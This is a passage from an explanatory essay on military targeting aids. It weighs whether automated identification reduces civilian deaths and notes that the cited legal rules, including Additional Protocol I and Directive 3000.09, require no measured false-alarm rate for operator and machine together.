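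In the earlier worked example, a gunner makes 45 wrong shots without an aid and 36 when he approves every flag. By Heller's reasoning, the nine people spared matter greatly, and it is hard to see why they should die because responsibility for the other 36 is harder to assign. American officials argue similarly in a 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification can reduce the risk to civilians.

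Bo's objections are strongest against a supplier who claims the aid will spare nine people but has measured neither number. They don't rule out comparing crews with and without an aid, and her point that human and machine errors are entangled is a reason to test the human and machine together. If such a test showed fewer wrong deaths with the aid, that would be a good reason to use it. But it wouldn't excuse an army that could have reduced the 36 to 18 by giving its gunners more time.

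### Does any rule require proof that the check works?

None of these rules sets a maximum false-alarm rate for the operator and the aid together, or expressly requires an army to measure that rate. Additional Protocol I requires precautions and a legal review but doesn't specify a test. Britain's standard of human involvement isn't numerical, and the UN instrument doesn't exist yet.

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to setting a standard for how well the gunner must catch the machine's mistakes. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing research into "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy", but it sets no threshold itself. Even if it did, the machine could meet the threshold while the gunner still approved most of its mistakes. The directive also requires training and a clear screen, which should help him, but a certificate shows only that he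 has had the training. Realistic operational tests could measure how many false alarms he would catch, because they can include trained crews, harmless targets and wrong labels.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said that people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). An army's lawyers could quantify that confidence without a new treaty by asking for the combined false-alarm rate as part of the weapon review. With about 10 days to finish the review, they would have to rely on existing tests.
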